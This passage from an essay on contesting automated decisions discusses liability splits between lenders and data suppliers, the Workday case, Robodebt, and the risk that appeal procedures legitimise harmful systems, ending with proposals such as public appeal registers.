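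Under the UN principles, a business that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one, as a later UN report on the right to a remedy notes. The principles don't specify how to divide the cost. A sensible rule would let the applicant take her whole complaint to the lender, which made the final decision and chose its suppliers. Suppose the wrong refusal forced her to take another loan that cost 1,200 more in interest. The lender would pay her that amount, then recover it from the data supplier if the supplier's record was wrong. She would need to win only one dispute, and the lender would have a reason to demand accurate data.

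This rule requires suppliers to give the lender enough information to investigate. In Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, the organizers of a workshop on government AI recommend that US government contracts require suppliers to design systems so that people can contest decisions, and bar them from using trade secrets to block a challenge. Private buyers could ask for the same terms, though a small lender may have little power to negotiate with a large supplier.

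Making the lender the first point of contact shouldn't let developers escape responsibility. In the Workday case, applicants allege that the software discriminated by race, age and disability across many employers. If they could challenge only the employers, they would have to bring the same complaint against each one. In July 2024, the court ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency but might be liable as the employers' agent. The case is unresolved.

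The best place to complain about a chatbot depends on the correction needed. If a school's homework app uses another company's model and repeats the fraud story, the school can block the story in the app, but only the model's developer can stop the model from repeating it in other products. The teacher may therefore need both to act, and requiring the school to forward her complaint to the developer would help.

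### Can an appeal make a bad system look acceptable?

A more radical criticism is that appeals can make systems that nobody should use seem legitimate. In Salta, Argentina, a provincial ministry and Microsoft developed a model to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Critics objected that it profiled poor and indigenous girls. If the ministry had offered an appeal, a girl could have argued that the model was wrong about her, but not that the government shouldn't be making the prediction at all. A smooth appeals process might even have made the project seem more reasonable.

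There is some evidence that procedure makes decisions seem more legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which people in China saw policies that followed legal forms as more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This held even for online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect, and an appeal provides these signs.

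*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* uses the term "legitimacy-washing" for procedures that look serious but constrain nobody. It also argues that even a good procedure has limits. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, may improve how Meta uses its power over public debate, but it can't justify Meta having that power.

Organizations can also use an appeal procedure to keep people out of court. When Arkansas residents sued over the algorithm that had cut their home care, the state argued that they first had to go through its own appeals. The state's supreme court rejected that argument. Under the UN principles, a company's grievance procedure must not block access to the courts or undermine trade unions.

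These problems are a reason to let people challenge the use of a system as well as its results. Appeals should still exist, because a harmful system can run for years before anyone stops it. Robodebt would have harmed more people if nobody had been able to get a debt cancelled. The workshop organizers argue in Lawfare that agencies shouldn't use AI techniques for decisions about individuals if people can't meaningfully contest the results. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* goes further and counts rejecting AI altogether as a form of contestation.

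Appeals could also help expose a bad system if the results were public. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any changes to the rules that follow. Australia's Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal publish its welfare decisions and that departments have a system for spotting the important ones. Another safeguard would be to suspend a rule automatically once an independent tribunal had rejected it several times, unless the government appealed and won. That could have stopped Robodebt by 2017, more than two years before it ended.
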